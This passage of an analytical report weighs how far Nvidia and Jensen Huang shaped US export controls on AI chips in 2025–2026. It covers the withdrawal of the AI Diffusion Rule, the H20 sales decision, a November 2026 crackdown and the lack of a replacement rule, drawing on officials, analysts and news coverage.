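The rule of November 2026 is evidence that Huang's standing mattered. It came out days after he resigned, and Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* calling it the latest sign of how the "Jensen Huang saga" was influencing policy. But officials had begun work on it months before Huang left. The rule was costly for Nvidia, which had stopped shipments to South-East Asia by 26 November, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East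 Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

Trade talks did not stop the 2026 rule either. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed out that BIS released it just before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. In July 2025, by contrast, the administration had loosened a chip control to help its negotiations with China.

Officials formally repealed the country caps rather than restoring them, even though Nvidia was in disgrace. This suggests that the caps had lost support in the administration for reasons other than Nvidia's influence. By then, though, companies had spent 18 months building data centres without caps, which would have made the caps harder to restore.

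### Who credits Nvidia

Most of the strong statements about Nvidia's influence concern the decision to let it sell H20 chips to China, not the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Semafor in July 2025 that he wasn't sure what led to the H20 decision, but "I think some CEOs talked the president into it".

Warren accused the administration of "appeasing Nvidia's CEO" over the H20 and mentioned his dinner at Mar-a-Lago. The dinner is weak evidence of his influence, since the government restricted the chip five days later. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, credited Beijing, saying China had been trying for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and "they have finally succeeded". Democrats on the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department why it was removing controls that it had justified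 on security grounds three months earlier (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

Other analysts described a wider shift in export policy. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS told Semafor that "the tech side has the upper hand" in the administration, at least for now. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that Silicon Valley companies were "demanding a veto" over China policy. Both spoke after the H20 reversal, while officials were debating whether to replace the AI Diffusion Rule at all.

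Four accounts of the withdrawal itself give Nvidia less credit, and none identifies it as the main cause. Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS had acted amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Steptoe thought the decision showed the administration's "receptiveness" to technology companies' concerns. Axios called the decision a win for chipmakers like Nvidia, while CSET emphasised diplomacy.

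### Timing, wording and the missing replacement

Nvidia could do little to affect the timing of the withdrawal, because the Biden administration had set the deadline that forced a decision. At most, Huang's appeal on 30 April reminded officials that the deadline was close.

The signs that Nvidia influenced how officials talked are stronger. BIS didn't mention Chinese competition in its reasons for withdrawing the rule in May, but by July Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent was warning against a "digital Belt and Road", a global network of Chinese technology. Rhodium noted that officials defending the H20 decision were repeating Nvidia's basic argument. Nvidia wasn't the only possible source, since the seven senators had made a similar argument about the AI Diffusion Rule in April.

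Lobbying most plausibly made a difference by helping to prevent a replacement rule. The simpler rule that BIS had promised needed a draft, agreement between departments and someone senior to push it through. Companies that preferred no rule only had to make one of these steps harder. Nvidia's reported lobbying spending rose sharply in the months after the withdrawal, though it also covered other issues.

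The strongest evidence that industry pressure mattered is that the Commerce Department dropped a tiered plan in March 2026 after American AI companies objected. Tom's Hardware credited the industry, not Nvidia in particular. Bessent's trade talks with China had also given the administration a reason to hold back in 2025, so companies were not the only cause of the delay.

House Democrats are looking into whether officials mishandled the investigation into chip diversion in Singapore, and have asked for records of it (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). Those records could provide more evidence of how Nvidia dealt with the department that had promised to replace the rule.
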